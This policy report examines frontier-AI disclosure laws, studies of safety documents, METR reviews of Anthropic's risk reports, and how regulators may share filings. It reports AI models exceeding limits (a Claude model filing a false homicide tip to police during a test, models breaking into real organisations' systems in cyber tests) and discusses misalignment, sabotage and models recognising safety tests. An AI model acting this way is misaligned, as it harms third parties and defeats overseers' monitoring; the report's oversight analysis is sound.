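If the American laws also required the ultimate parent to file, as the tax rules do, the Japanese company would have to submit a short statement on the whole group. The statement could identify which company trained the model, who owns the weights, where the computers are, who handles customers' reports and who employs the safety staff. The regulator would know where to send its questions, and a company with $30 billion in revenue would be responsible for the answers.

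The laboratory should still write the technical documents. Executives at an electronics company are unlikely to understand a biological-weapons test as well as the scientists who ran it, so requiring the parent in Tokyo to write all the documents could make them less accurate. The parent would have to confirm that the account was complete and supply any information the laboratory lacked.

New York would find it at least as hard to collect a penalty in Japan as in Canada. It could instead bar the Irish company from selling the model in the state until the parent had filed. This would extend a condition that large developers already face, and it would put pressure on the company that customers pay. A group that earned little in New York might leave the market rather than have the parent file.

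Smaller amendments would deal with several of the gaps. A legislature could define deployment as release to anyone outside the group, treat what an affiliate knows about an incident as known to the developer, and extend the whistleblower clause to affiliates' staff. These changes would be enough in a group whose companies cooperate, but they would not help a Canadian laboratory whose parent refused to show it the data centre's access logs, because a subsidiary can't give orders to its parent.

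## Whether disclosure yields accurate and useful information

Even when a law puts the disclosure duty on the right company, the resulting document may be of little use. The company may leave out an important fact, or describe its tests accurately but in terms that can't be compared with another company's. Or the officials who receive the document may not have time to read it. Several studies score what companies publish, and a few outside reviewers have compared a public document with a fuller version, but there is very little evidence on how well officials read what they receive.

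### What companies promise in their frameworks

In December 2025 researchers at SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk management, scored the safety frameworks of 12 companies against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as nuclear power and aviation. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) gives supporting quotations and a reason for each score.

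Anthropic scored highest, at 34 percent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 percent. The median was 18 percent. Stelling and colleagues also calculated that a company matching the best mark any company got on each criterion would score 54 percent. A company with the median score could therefore triple it by copying its rivals.

Copying would help most with governance, where the best marks add up to 75 percent and the median is 20 percent. For risk analysis, the best marks add up to only 39 percent. This may be because companies can adopt audit committees like those in banking, whereas methods for estimating the risk from a new model are still at an early stage. If so, a legislature could reasonably demand better governance now but would have to wait for better risk analysis.

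The wording of the promises is a bigger problem for enforcement. Most companies use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for serious steps like pausing development, so a company can keep its promise by briefly discussing a pause. All 12 companies scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk they would accept, and seven scored zero on involving internal auditors. Several measure risk relative to their competitors, which would let standards fall across the industry without anyone breaking a commitment.

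These scores measure what companies wrote down, so a careless company with a good drafter may outscore a careful one that writes little. The scoring criteria also come from an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, who accept that low scores may be natural in such a young field. The study came out just before SB 53's duties began, so it gives a baseline for the law but can't show whether the law has worked.

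### Three years of the Transparency Index

The Foundation Model Transparency Index covers much more than safety, with 100 indicators that run from training data to the way customers use a model. Its average score rose sharply in 2024 and fell almost as sharply the next year, as Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, report:

| Edition | Companies | Average out of 100 | Where the information came from |
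|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 10 | 37 | Researchers searched public sources |
| 2024 | 14 | 58 | Every company submitted a report |
| 2025 | 13 | 41 | Seven companies submitted reports; researchers searched for the other six |

The average score was high only in 2024, when every company filled in the form. That year, companies made new information public on an average of 16.6 indicators each because the index team asked. For 2025, the team rewrote the indicators and scored some secretive companies for the first time, including xAI, which got 14. Six companies, including Anthropic and Mistral, did not send a usable report. Some of the fall in the average from 2024 to 2025 therefore reflects harder questions, a different group of companies and less cooperation.

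Some of the decline in scores reflects less disclosure, though. In 2024 the Israeli developer AI21 Labs disclosed how much computing power and energy it had used to train its model, but in 2025 it did not, which a change of indicators can't explain. Among companies scored in both years, Mistral lost 37 points, Meta 29, OpenAI 14, Google 6, Anthropic 5 and Amazon 2. The last three drops are small enough that the new method could fully account for them.

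Companies said least about training data, computing power, and what happens to their models after release. They published far more about safety tests, but often without enough detail for an outsider to repeat them. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its test questions. This is a serious gap because a model that has already seen the questions can score well without having the skill being tested. If a model learned from its training data to recognise a safety test, reassuring results from that test could also be worthless.

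### Why one company can score 14 and 80

A third study, also from December 2025, automated the scoring. For *AI Transparency Atlas*, Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025) built a program that searches the web for a model's documentation and passes what it finds to three language models. Each one rates a topic as detailed, merely mentioned or absent, and the program uses the majority rating. It scored 50 models for less than $3 in total.

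It gave xAI about 80 percent. The Transparency Index had given the same company 14 out of 100.

Both results can be right, because the studies measured different things. The index has a large section on data, computing power and other inputs, which xAI says little about. Mamirov and colleagues gave 45 percent of the marks to safety tests and critical risks, which xAI writes about at some length. But a high score in their study doesn't mean much for catastrophic risk, because chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons together account for only five percent of the marks and cyberattacks for another five. A company could publish nothing about either and still get 90 percent. Having three language models vote on the scores also protects against errors less than it appears to, since all three may make the same mistake.

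Disclosures are harder to compare when developers organize them differently. Mamirov and colleagues found 947 different section headings in documents on five leading models and 100 model cards (short documents that accompany a model) from Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Information on how to use a model appeared under 97 of these headings, and information on evaluation under 52. The study used a program to match up the headings, but a program can't make differently designed safety tests comparable.

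Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, sees more basic problems than format. Companies don't make structured, standardised claims about risk that an outsider could clearly confirm or refute, and researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control. On this view, a regulator that issues a standard form too early will get consistent answers to poorly chosen questions. That seems right for loss of control, but it is less convincing for simpler facts, such as how many people took part in a test or whether the model's refusals were switched off, which every company could already report in the same way.

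### What reviewers found in the fuller version

The best evidence on what developers leave out comes from METR, which has read unpublished versions of several Anthropic documents. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low, up from very low in February. Misalignment means that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend.

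Three METR researchers then reviewed the internal version in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). Their best guess was also that the risk was low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do great harm. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk.

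They had also seen examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, which persuaded them that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who read only the published report would have reached the same conclusion about the overall risk but been too optimistic about monitoring, one of the main protections against it. That error will matter more as models improve, because limited capability will no longer be a reason to consider the risk low.

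Jurkovic and colleagues described their review as relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's report and did not test the systems it described. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted passages, but did neither.

METR's other reviews of Anthropic follow a similar pattern. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), from March, METR accepted that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 was very low but found several of the supporting claims weak. In May, METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic's conclusion in the February report's section on AI systems that automate research, but found that the evidence presented did not adequately support it. In its November review of the August report's section on the same subject, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that catastrophic risk had been low,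 but found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold.

For the November review, METR had much wider access to unpublished data, which made its judgement better informed but harder for the public to check. METR's companion study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. It reports that the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions, and it listed the kinds of evidence it could not discuss. Much of the redacted evidence was open to more than one interpretation, so a second reviewer might have read it differently.

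Heavy redaction isn't inevitable. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot study in February and March 2026, and METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that, except where it notes otherwise, no redacted information was important to its conclusions. But the companies had volunteered. Most of the detailed comparisons between public and private documents also concern Anthropic, which gives evaluators unusually wide access, so they are poor evidence about companies that give them none.

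### Facts that surface late

Sometimes a document omits a fact because the company doesn't know it yet. On the night of 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website during an automated test in which it invented tasks to perform on randomly chosen web pages. The tip described someone "matching the description" near the scene. Anthropic had told the model not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but had not ruled out filling in forms, according to The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*.

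The police site marked the AI model's false homicide tip as spam, and it never reached investigators. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip* reports that Anthropic discovered the incident on 28 September and told the police on 7 October. The public learned of it on 9 October. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

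The police heard after 81 days, and Anthropic had not noticed for the first 72. A reporting deadline would not have shortened those 72 days, because California's 15-day limit starts when the developer discovers an incident. The remaining nine days fall within that limit. The tip probably wasn't a reportable incident under the American laws anyway, since nobody was hurt and the model was not trying to deceive Anthropic. An earlier warning would have required better monitoring of the test, which a duty to write another document would not have provided.

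On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. It had found them by searching about 141,000 transcripts, but the search missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth break-in, from January. Staff came across that set in August while assembling material for METR. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as severe (Anthropic, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, 2026).

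The July disclosure was therefore incomplete, apparently by accident, and the company found the gap because it was preparing to hand files to an outsider. This supports outside access regardless of the outsider's skill, because people check files more carefully when someone else is about to see them. It is only one case, though, and a company that treats every audit as a threat might respond by keeping fewer records.

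The August risk report contained another late disclosure. Anthropic uses filters to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon, but the filters did not run from May 2025 to April 2026 on traffic from the platforms where people rate the models' answers for training. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that about 50,000 people had access without the filters and produced roughly 133 million exchanges. During those 11 months, anyone who assumed the company's description of its filters applied to all its traffic would have been wrong. Anthropic disclosed the lapse itself, so the case also counts in favour of detailed risk reports, although a company that published less would look safer.

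### The first year of SB 53

SB 53 has produced less evidence in its first year than its supporters hoped. One difficulty is deciding what counts as a violation, which Stelling and colleagues note remains legally unclear.

A company that drafts its own rules has an advantage in arguments about what they mean. In an early dispute over SB 53, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI in February 2026 of breaking the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI had treated the model as highly capable in cybersecurity, and the group argued that the company's framework therefore required extra safeguards against misalignment. OpenAI replied that those safeguards were for models that could also work autonomously for long periods, and said it had complied with the law. It conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous.

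Outside groups can make such accusations. The Pulse of NH reports that Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology, a non-profit, has sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach, in a case the company calls meritless. Even if the suit succeeds, it can't lead to a penalty under SB 53, because only the attorney general can seek one.

Critics also fault what companies leave out of the binding document. The policy advocate Nathan Calvin has objected that Anthropic's legal framework has no binding provisions on how the company uses models internally. According to Zvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended this omission as necessary for flexibility. His defence is understandable, since the company's science changes every few months, but it supports the worry that enforcement discourages strong promises.

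The number of incident reports should soon become clearer. From 1 January 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must produce an anonymised, aggregated summary each year of the critical safety incidents it has reviewed. The attorney general must produce a similar summary of whistleblowers' reports. The individual filings will stay confidential, so outsiders can count incidents but not judge how well anyone handled them.

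A low count could mean that models caused few serious incidents, that companies missed some, or that the definition was too narrow to include others. The total would omit the Philadelphia tip and probably most of the break-ins during testing, although they are among the most informative events of the year.

### Who reads the documents

Anyone can read a public document, but few people finish a long one. Anthropic's August report runs to 186 pages, and Zvi's commentary on it, *Anthropic Risk Report*, says it contains a great deal of new information for readers willing to work through it. The Transparency Index team took a year to compile its index for 13 companies. Journalists can't do that much work for every new model, so most people will learn about a report from whichever part of it makes the news.

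For a regulator, reading the summaries is easier than knowing what they ought to contain and following up in the records behind them. If six large developers each sent California a summary every three months, the office would receive 24 a year, or about one a fortnight, and one competent official could read them all.

Those records are enormous. In its wider search for break-ins, Anthropic used a first scan to pick out 9.2 million transcripts, then had Claude review them. An auditor would need a similar method and a way to check that the model was reviewing other models' transcripts honestly. An office could use the cheap program that Mamirov and colleagues built to find out within minutes which topics a developer had skipped, but not whether the developer's answers were true.

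Staff numbers are a common worry about outside evaluation too. When Anthropic gave six METR staff employee-level access in October, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs objected, "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab", as quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He pointed out that large banks have whole teams of resident examiners. This is one consultant's opinion, and small METR teams have already found important weaknesses. But those teams chose where to look, and finding a weakness in one system takes far fewer people than showing that the others are sound.

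### What each approach would fix

The four positions on disclosure would help with different parts of the problem:

| Approach | Missing facts | Documents that can't be compared | Too few capable readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publication | Exposes a missing topic, but rarely a missing fact | Helps only if the law sets common questions | Helps, because anyone can read and criticise |
| Filing with a regulator, plus audits | Helps most, because officials can demand the rest | Helps if the regulator also sets common measures | Makes the shortage worse unless the office hires experts |
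| Voluntary disclosure | Can produce candid material from willing companies | Does little, as the Hiroshima reports suggest | Helps if evaluators have the time and access |
| Exchange between states | Passes on any gap in the original filing | Gives states a reason to agree on one form | Lets offices share expertise and divide the work |

None of them deals fully with facts the developer doesn't know. An auditor may find some by chance, and preparing for an audit may uncover others, as it did with the January break-in. To uncover the rest, a law would have to require monitoring as well as disclosure. OpenAI is right to ask California to do this for training and evaluation.

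Of the three failures, omission has the strongest evidence. Reviewers who saw more than the public repeatedly found the case for safety weaker than it looked, even when they accepted the conclusion. That favours filing and outside checks over publication alone. Comparability is the easiest to improve, at least for simple facts, because it mostly needs someone with authority to choose the questions. The shortage of readers is the hardest to assess from outside, and a government could easily ignore it because the statistics don't show whether anyone has read a filing.

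### No study of the effect on safety

No study yet isolates the effect of mandatory AI disclosure on safety. The scores above rate documents and the reviews describe one company's arguments in detail, so neither shows that a disclosure law made a model less dangerous.

The closest thing to a comparison comes from Wan and colleagues, who found that companies that signed the EU's Code of Practice scored slightly higher than those that did not. Most of the difference came from areas like usage policies, which have little to do with catastrophic risk. Signing was also voluntary, and more open companies may have been more likely to sign.

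There are too few frontier developers for the kind of comparison tax researchers could make between hundreds of companies on either side of a revenue threshold. The largest developers also came under California's law on the same day. Many had already published safety frameworks, so a researcher can't assume that everything they published in 2026 was a response to the law. Catastrophes are too rare to measure the law's effect by counting them, and incident reports may rise when a law works because companies look harder for incidents.

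In a smaller study, researchers could compare the same companies' documents from before and after January 2026, checking for specific facts such as the size of each test, the name of the outside evaluator and the result that would have stopped the release. From 2028, they could also compare what companies told the public with what Illinois's auditors found, if the redacted audit reports contain enough detail. These comparisons would show whether the law had produced better information. To show that it had produced safer models, researchers would also need to find decisions that changed because of it, such as a release that a company delayed after an auditor's question.

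## What regulators may share with each other today

Officials who doubt a developer's filing could learn a lot by asking a foreign regulator what the company filed there. Suppose a developer tells the AI Office that 14 of 30 novices completed a dangerous procedure with its model's help, but tells South Korea's science ministry only that the model gave "limited help". Either office would question the company if it could see both files. But the disclosure laws are written mostly for domestic readers, so an official must find a legal basis before answering a foreign colleague.

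### What a lawful exchange needs

An authority that obtains documents under a statute can normally use them only for the purposes the statute allows. To send them abroad, it needs a legal gateway, meaning a rule that permits the transfer. An official who sends documents without one may be breaking the law, even if the recipient is a close ally.

The recipient then has to promise to keep the file confidential, and its own law has to allow it to keep that promise. A promise from an office in Ottawa gives little protection if a journalist can get the file through a freedom-of-information request, or if a court can order the office to produce it in a lawsuit between two AI companies.

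The sender will also want to limit how the recipient uses the file, because a government can misuse a document without publishing it. Tax authorities, for example, already accept that they may not calculate a tax bill from a foreign group's report. An AI regulator might similarly agree that it may use a test result to plan its own tests and warn hospitals in its country, but may not show it to a domestic developer.

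The file also needs a more secure route than ordinary email, because it explains how testers got past a model's safeguards. In October 2026 Britain and Canada agreed to improve their information-sharing, including through "appropriate Five Eyes channels for sensitive reporting", according to the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026). The Five Eyes countries (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) are an intelligence alliance and already have systems for sending each other secrets. The EU, Japan and South Korea are not members and would need another route.

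A developer's consent can remove much of the legal difficulty. A company can generally show its own documents to any government, or allow one government to forward them to another. But a developer is least likely to consent when the foreign regulator most wants the file, for example because that regulator suspects the company of giving different regulators different accounts.

### Why a memorandum cannot override a secrecy rule

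A memorandum of understanding records what two authorities intend to do. Ministers or officials sign it without needing a legislature's approval, so it can't change a statute. The federal Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for US government employees to disclose trade secrets they learn through their work, unless the law authorises the disclosure. A memorandum promising cooperation would not authorise an employee to send a developer's secret algorithm to a UK regulator.

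The *Memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety collaboration between Australia and Canada* (Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2026), signed in March 2026, shows how cautiously governments word these documents. It lets the two countries exchange information on AI risks, methods, tools and evaluations, but only in accordance with their own laws and policies. It does not authorise them to share material with a government security classification, and it creates no legally binding rights or obligations.

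The protection for what they do share is fairly weak. The recipient is expected to treat the material as confidential, subject to its own laws. If it intends to disclose something to a third party, it will "seek to provide reasonable notice". Neither country can take a dispute to a court or tribunal. If Canada leaked an Australian test result, Australia could complain, stop sending material and end the memorandum with six months' notice, but it could not claim damages.

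A memorandum is much more useful when a statute already lets an authority share confidential information with a foreign body that promises to protect it. The two sides can then use the memorandum to record that promise, name the people who may receive files and agree on how to handle requests. Without that permission, they can make the same promises but cannot lawfully send each other confidential information.

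### The arrangements between AI institutes

The British and American AI safety institutes were the first to sign such a memorandum, on 1 April 2024. According to the UK government's *Collaboration on the safety of AI* (2024), they intended to develop a shared approach to testing models, carry out joint research, consider exchanging staff and share information "across the breadth of their activities". The sharing still had to be "in accordance with national laws and regulations, and contracts".

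The word "contracts" matters because both institutes depend on voluntary agreements with developers. If a developer lets the British institute test an unreleased model on condition that the results stay in Britain, the memorandum doesn't release the institute from that condition. The only joint test the two governments specifically planned was on a publicly accessible model, which avoided most of this problem.

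Two weeks after signing the memorandum, the British minister told MPs that the institutes were already aligning their scientific methods (UK Parliament, *UK-US Partnership on AI safety research*, 2024). The published summary uses "intend" throughout to describe what the two sides will do, as governments usually do in non-binding arrangements. It does not mention compelled filings. Neither institute had general powers to demand documents from developers, so they had few such filings to exchange.

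Britain and Australia signed a similar memorandum in Canberra on 25 May 2026, when Australia was still setting up its institute. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Overview of the memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety and security* (2026) lists information on new capabilities and risks, good practice in testing, and joint research. The UK government's *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks* adds staff exchanges and work on how AI could help both cyberattackers and defenders. The memorandum is probably non-binding, like Australia's agreement with Canada. Neither country has a law requiring frontier developers to file safety documents, so the memorandum deals with research and testing.

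Suppose the British institute finds that a released model can plan a network intrusion without human help. Under this arrangement, it could tell its Australian counterpart what the model did and how to test for the same skill. It would have to check its agreement with the developer before sending the transcripts.

The widest arrangement is the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. According to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, it began in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and changed its name after a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, when Britain also became its coordinator. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists ten members: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South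 Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States.

The Network's new name reflects a narrower purpose. At the first meeting, members agreed to share research, technical tools and the results of domestic evaluations "as appropriate" (Thurnherr, 2025, *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share with an International Network of AISIs?*). Their more recent work is mainly about how to test models well. The Network's first guidance on good practice, completed around the time of its 2026 meeting in Seoul, explains how evaluators should choose benchmarks, bring out a model's full abilities, keep logs, and make results comparable by reporting settings and scoring rules.

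This is useful preparation for exchanging filings, because European and Korean testers who followed the guidance would be more likely to mean the same thing by "limited help". But the guidance gives no member a right to another's files, and the Network has no treaty that would create one. Members also have their own interests to protect. The US centre, CAISI, intends to keep advocating for American interests in the Network's discussions, according to NIST (2026).

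Canada's institute has written a paper for the Network on what evaluators should share. According to the AI Security Institute's summary, it favours being open about a test's purpose and methods but withholding sensitive material, such as weapons-related datasets and the details of successful jailbreaks. Published test questions may also end up in the training data of later models. Sharing only among trusted institutes would reduce these risks, but the material could still leak.

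The memoranda mostly connect institutes that test models, while regulators hold the filings that developers must submit. The EU is the main exception, because it belongs to the Network and its AI Office receives filings under the AI Act. The AI Office also has an administrative arrangement with Singapore's institute, which EU Reporter's *EU and Singapore strengthen co-operation on AI safety* describes as the beginning of cooperation between the two bodies. California's Office of Emergency Services receives the filings under SB 53 but is not a member of the Network, and its own statute determines what it may share.

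### The EU's conditional gateway

Article 78 of the EU AI Act requires the Commission, national authorities and others who apply the Act to protect confidential information they obtain in the process. This duty covers documents that providers of general-purpose models supply. *Recital 167*, in the Act's explanatory preamble, lists the interests at stake, including intellectual property, trade secrets and national security.

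The same article lets the Commission and member states exchange confidential information with regulatory authorities outside the EU where necessary, if the two sides have concluded a confidentiality arrangement that guarantees adequate protection. The exchange must also comply with any relevant international or trade agreements. The wording seems to allow something less formal than a treaty, so a suitable memorandum might be enough. No such arrangement appears to exist yet for frontier model filings.

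The gateway is also limited to "regulatory authorities". Britain's AI Security Institute has more experience of testing frontier models than most regulators, but it doesn't regulate anyone. The AI Office might therefore have to send a file to a British regulator that understood it less well, or argue that the institute qualifies because it is part of a government department. Britain could resolve this by giving the institute a statutory role.

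*Looking Ahead* (Thurnherr, Uuk and colleagues, March 2025) examines how the AI Office and the British institute could work together. It uses four levels of engagement, which are collaboration, coordination, communication and separation, and notes that the two bodies' mandates overlap. The two bodies need no special gateway to communicate about test methods, but they would need one to work jointly on a provider's confidential model report, unless the provider agreed.

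### What California may pass on

SB 53 has no equivalent gateway. The section that Counsel Stack reproduces lets the attorney general or the Office of Emergency Services send incident and whistleblower reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or appropriate state agencies. Before sending a report, they must "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity and national security.

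The section does not expressly forbid sending a report to a foreign regulator. But because it lists permitted recipients, a court could well infer that the legislature meant to exclude others, and a cautious official would infer the same. California could send a report to a federal agency, which might then forward it abroad if federal law allowed. SB 53 sets no conditions on what the federal recipient does with the report.

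The quarterly summaries of risk from internal use are more tightly restricted. The clause on passing reports to other bodies doesn't mention them, so the office has no express power to share them, even with the federal government. It must also limit access to staff with a specific need to know. California can therefore most readily share reports about incidents that have already happened, although the summaries may contain the earliest evidence of a dangerous capability.

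A foreign regulator also can't get the documents through a public records request, because incident reports, internal-use summaries and whistleblowers' reports are all exempt from California's Public Records Act. The exemption blocks requests under that Act but doesn't create a power to send the documents to anyone. From 2027, the most foreign officials may see is the state's anonymised annual summary of incidents, if California publishes it.

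An emergency may be different, because the developer itself must warn an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Suppose a model has disrupted a hospital's systems in Toronto and patients are in danger. The statute does not require the authority to be American, so the developer could arguably meet this duty by calling the Toronto police. It would still have to file an ordinary incident report with California, and the state's office would have no express power to send that report to Canada.

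If California accepts a federal incident-reporting rule in place of its own, developers may no longer have to report to the state. The federal agency would then hold the report, and federal law would determine whether the agency could share it abroad.

### Sharing with the states under the FRONTIER Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' July 2026 version of the FRONTIER Act would let any state attorney general opt in to receive the incident reports and confidential risk reports that developers send to the Under Secretary of Commerce. These would include the quarterly internal-use summaries that California lacks clear authority to share even with the federal government. The Under Secretary could make rules for sending the reports securely.

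Attorneys general who opted in would also get redacted audit reports directly from developers. They could sue for penalties after notifying the federal attorney general, or give notice when filing suit if earlier notice was not feasible. The bill would therefore let officials use shared information much more forcefully than tax authorities accept, since an official in Texas could use a report filed in Washington to bring a case. That is easier to accept when the sender and recipient enforce the same statute.

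The opt-in has a possible weakness. States would join under regulations that, under the bill, the Under Secretary "may" write but doesn't have to. An Under Secretary who didn't want to share could leave them unwritten, and an attorney general would have to argue in court that the right to opt in existed anyway. Changing "may" to "shall" would remove the doubt.

The number of recipients would also be a problem. The bill would limit access to staff with a specific need to know, yet all 50 states could request the same reports. If each office had an independent 1 percent chance of a serious breach each year, the yearly chance of at least one across the states and the federal office would be about 40 percent. Giving most states a shorter summary, and full files only to those investigating a case, would be safer.

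The opt-in clause is for state attorneys general and gives foreign regulators no similar right. A similar clause for other countries could let each one apply once, meet a security standard and then receive a defined set of reports automatically, instead of justifying each request.

### Three levels of sharing between institutes

Officials must decide what they should share as well as what the law allows them to share. Thurnherr proposes that the British and American institutes ask whether the information contains a company's proprietary material, and whether a leak could help someone build more capable systems or threaten national security. If the answer to both questions is no, the institutes should normally share the information with the whole Network. If the answer to either is yes, they should keep it from the Network for now, though they might share it with a trusted ally. They should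 decide unclear cases one by one.

This produces three levels:

| Level in the proposal | Example | How to share it |
|---|---|---|
| "No Brainers" | A definition of an AI incident, including how much damage counts | With the whole Network by default |
| "Gray Area" | Results of tests before release, shared after the model is out | Case by case |
| "High Trust" | The same results, shared before release | Not with the Network by default, but perhaps with a close ally |

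The first level is more valuable than it looks. If two governments define incidents differently, they will learn very little from exchanging totals. California and the EU code, for example, differ on when the theft of model weights counts as an incident. Definitions contain no company secrets, so an institute could start discussing them without a new law.

A test result can move from the third level to the second on the day a company releases its model. Before release, competitors could learn from a leak what is coming, and spies could learn which model is worth stealing. After release, anyone can test the model, so keeping the result secret matters less. Detailed test methods remain at the second level because testers sometimes have to work to draw out a model's dangerous ability, and a criminal could copy their technique.

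Pistillo and Stix (2024) propose earlier warnings in *Pre-Deployment Information Sharing*. Developers would tell their national institute about "precursory capabilities", early steps towards a dangerous ability, as soon as internal tests reveal them. For example, a model that can spot why a laboratory culture failed may still be far from guiding a novice through making a weapon, but the first skill is a reason to watch for the second. Institutes would tell their foreign counterparts before the model's release, provided the recipient could protect the information. Security would become stricter as the capability approached a dangerous level, and the institute could classify the information if necessary.

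The disagreement is partly about timing. A warning is most useful before release, when other governments can still prepare, but that is also when a leak would do the most harm. Pistillo and Stix note that capability progress in one region may create risk in others. They found that none of the outside voluntary frameworks they reviewed required developers to share capability information before release. Thurnherr worries that companies would give their institute less access if it passed early results to ten governments, since most of that access is voluntary.

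Sharing the warning more widely than the evidence would partly address both concerns. An institute could tell every Network member that a coming model is much better at finding software flaws, then give the test records only to allies with secure systems. Even the warning alone could show competitors which line of research had succeeded. That risk seems acceptable if it gives hospitals and banks time to prepare, though a company about to launch a product may disagree.

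Neither proposal was designed mainly for compelled filings. Thurnherr notes that keeping companies cooperative would matter less if the institutes gained stronger powers to demand information. A leak would still be dangerous. For example, a report of a cyberattack on a frontier developer belongs in the "High Trust" level if it contains enough detail to show others how to break in. Many incident reports that regulators now require could fall into that level, so a single rule for sharing all filings would be too crude.

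### The EU–UK agreement on technology suppliers

Financial regulators have already worked out how to share confidential information about some of the same companies. If a large cloud provider fails, hundreds of banks in several countries may stop working at once. Three EU financial authorities and three British ones therefore signed a memorandum on suppliers they consider critical. The EBA's *The European Supervisory Authorities and UK financial regulators sign Memorandum of Understanding* (2026) dates the signing to 14 January 2026, but the law firm Mayer Brown (2026) dates it to 12 January.

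The memorandum applies to suppliers that both the EU and Britain have designated as critical. The EU designated 19 in November 2025, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, according to Insurance Journal's *UK Regulators Agree Deal to Coordinate With EU on Critical Third-Party Tech Providers* (2026). The arrangement can therefore cover at most 19 suppliers unless the EU adds more.

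The law firm Covington explains the main terms. Each side will use "best endeavours" to send information that it reasonably thinks is material to the other's oversight, where the law and practical conditions allow. This can include:

- findings from inspections and investigations;
- new concerns about a supplier;
- notice that a supplier has broken the rules;
- documents that the supplier itself sent to the other side.

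The recipient must keep the information confidential as far as the law allows, except where the memorandum permits disclosure or a legally enforceable demand requires it. The authorities will also help each other with inspections, though an inspection under the EU rules may need the supplier's consent. The Bank of England's *UK and EU regulators sign Memorandum of Understanding to strengthen oversight* (2026) confirms that the arrangement also covers coordination during incidents.

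Covington advises suppliers to keep their submissions to the two sides consistent, because each side may now read what the other received. AI regulators would also welcome consistent submissions, and Brussels and London wouldn't need to exchange information often to encourage them.

The memorandum works because statutes on both sides already gave the authorities a lawful basis for sharing information. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act and Britain's amended Financial Services and Markets Act both provide for supervising critical suppliers, and Covington describes the memorandum as putting into practice the cooperation that the two regimes envisage. AI regulators have tended to start with a memorandum, before they have such a legal basis.

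If Britain has also designated Google's cloud business, an EU authority can tell the Bank of England about a weakness in Google's data centres. The AI Office has no comparable arrangement for telling a British body that a Google model gave novices dangerous help. The cloud information may be just as commercially sensitive, so secrecy alone can't explain the difference. Legislators have not yet fully provided for sharing information about AI models.

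The financial memorandum is less than a year old, and its "best endeavours" wording lets each authority share little. It is stronger evidence that regulators can lawfully exchange information than that they will do so generously. It also relies on two groups of experienced supervisors with compatible secrecy rules, and an AI institute founded last year may not have comparable experience or rules.

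### What financial regulators found in the way

The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators from the major economies, surveyed authorities on sharing information about cyber incidents. According to its *Cross-border and cross-sectoral issues* (2023), the two main barriers were that some authorities lacked the laws or agreements they needed to share, and that others were concerned about how recipients would treat protected information. Most authorities met fewer obstacles once they had a memorandum or legal gateway, as long as they stayed within its terms.

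This supports creating gateways for AI filings, but sharing also depends on authorities' willingness. The FSB found that cross-border sharing is "appetite-driven", meaning that authorities send more to partners they trust and have worked with before. Most prefer bilateral agreements, which have produced an uneven patchwork. Multilateral agreements exist, but usually among authorities that already trust each other.

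AI institutes have begun in the same way, with Britain signing separate agreements with the United States, Canada and Australia. Covering every pair of the Network's ten members would take 45 agreements. A single agreement with common security rules would be easier to maintain, and each member could still choose its partners, as tax authorities do. The weaker members would probably have to accept summaries until they had shown they could protect full files.

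### Who can lawfully send what to whom

| Who holds the information | What it may send | To whom | Main condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | Confidential filings | Regulatory authorities outside the EU | A confidentiality arrangement with adequate protection, which appears not to exist yet for frontier model filings |
| California's attorney general or Office of Emergency Services | Incident and whistleblower reports | State bodies and the federal government | Must strongly consider security and trade secrets; the law lists no foreign recipient |
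| California's Office of Emergency Services | Internal-use risk summaries | No outside recipient listed | Access only for staff who need to know |
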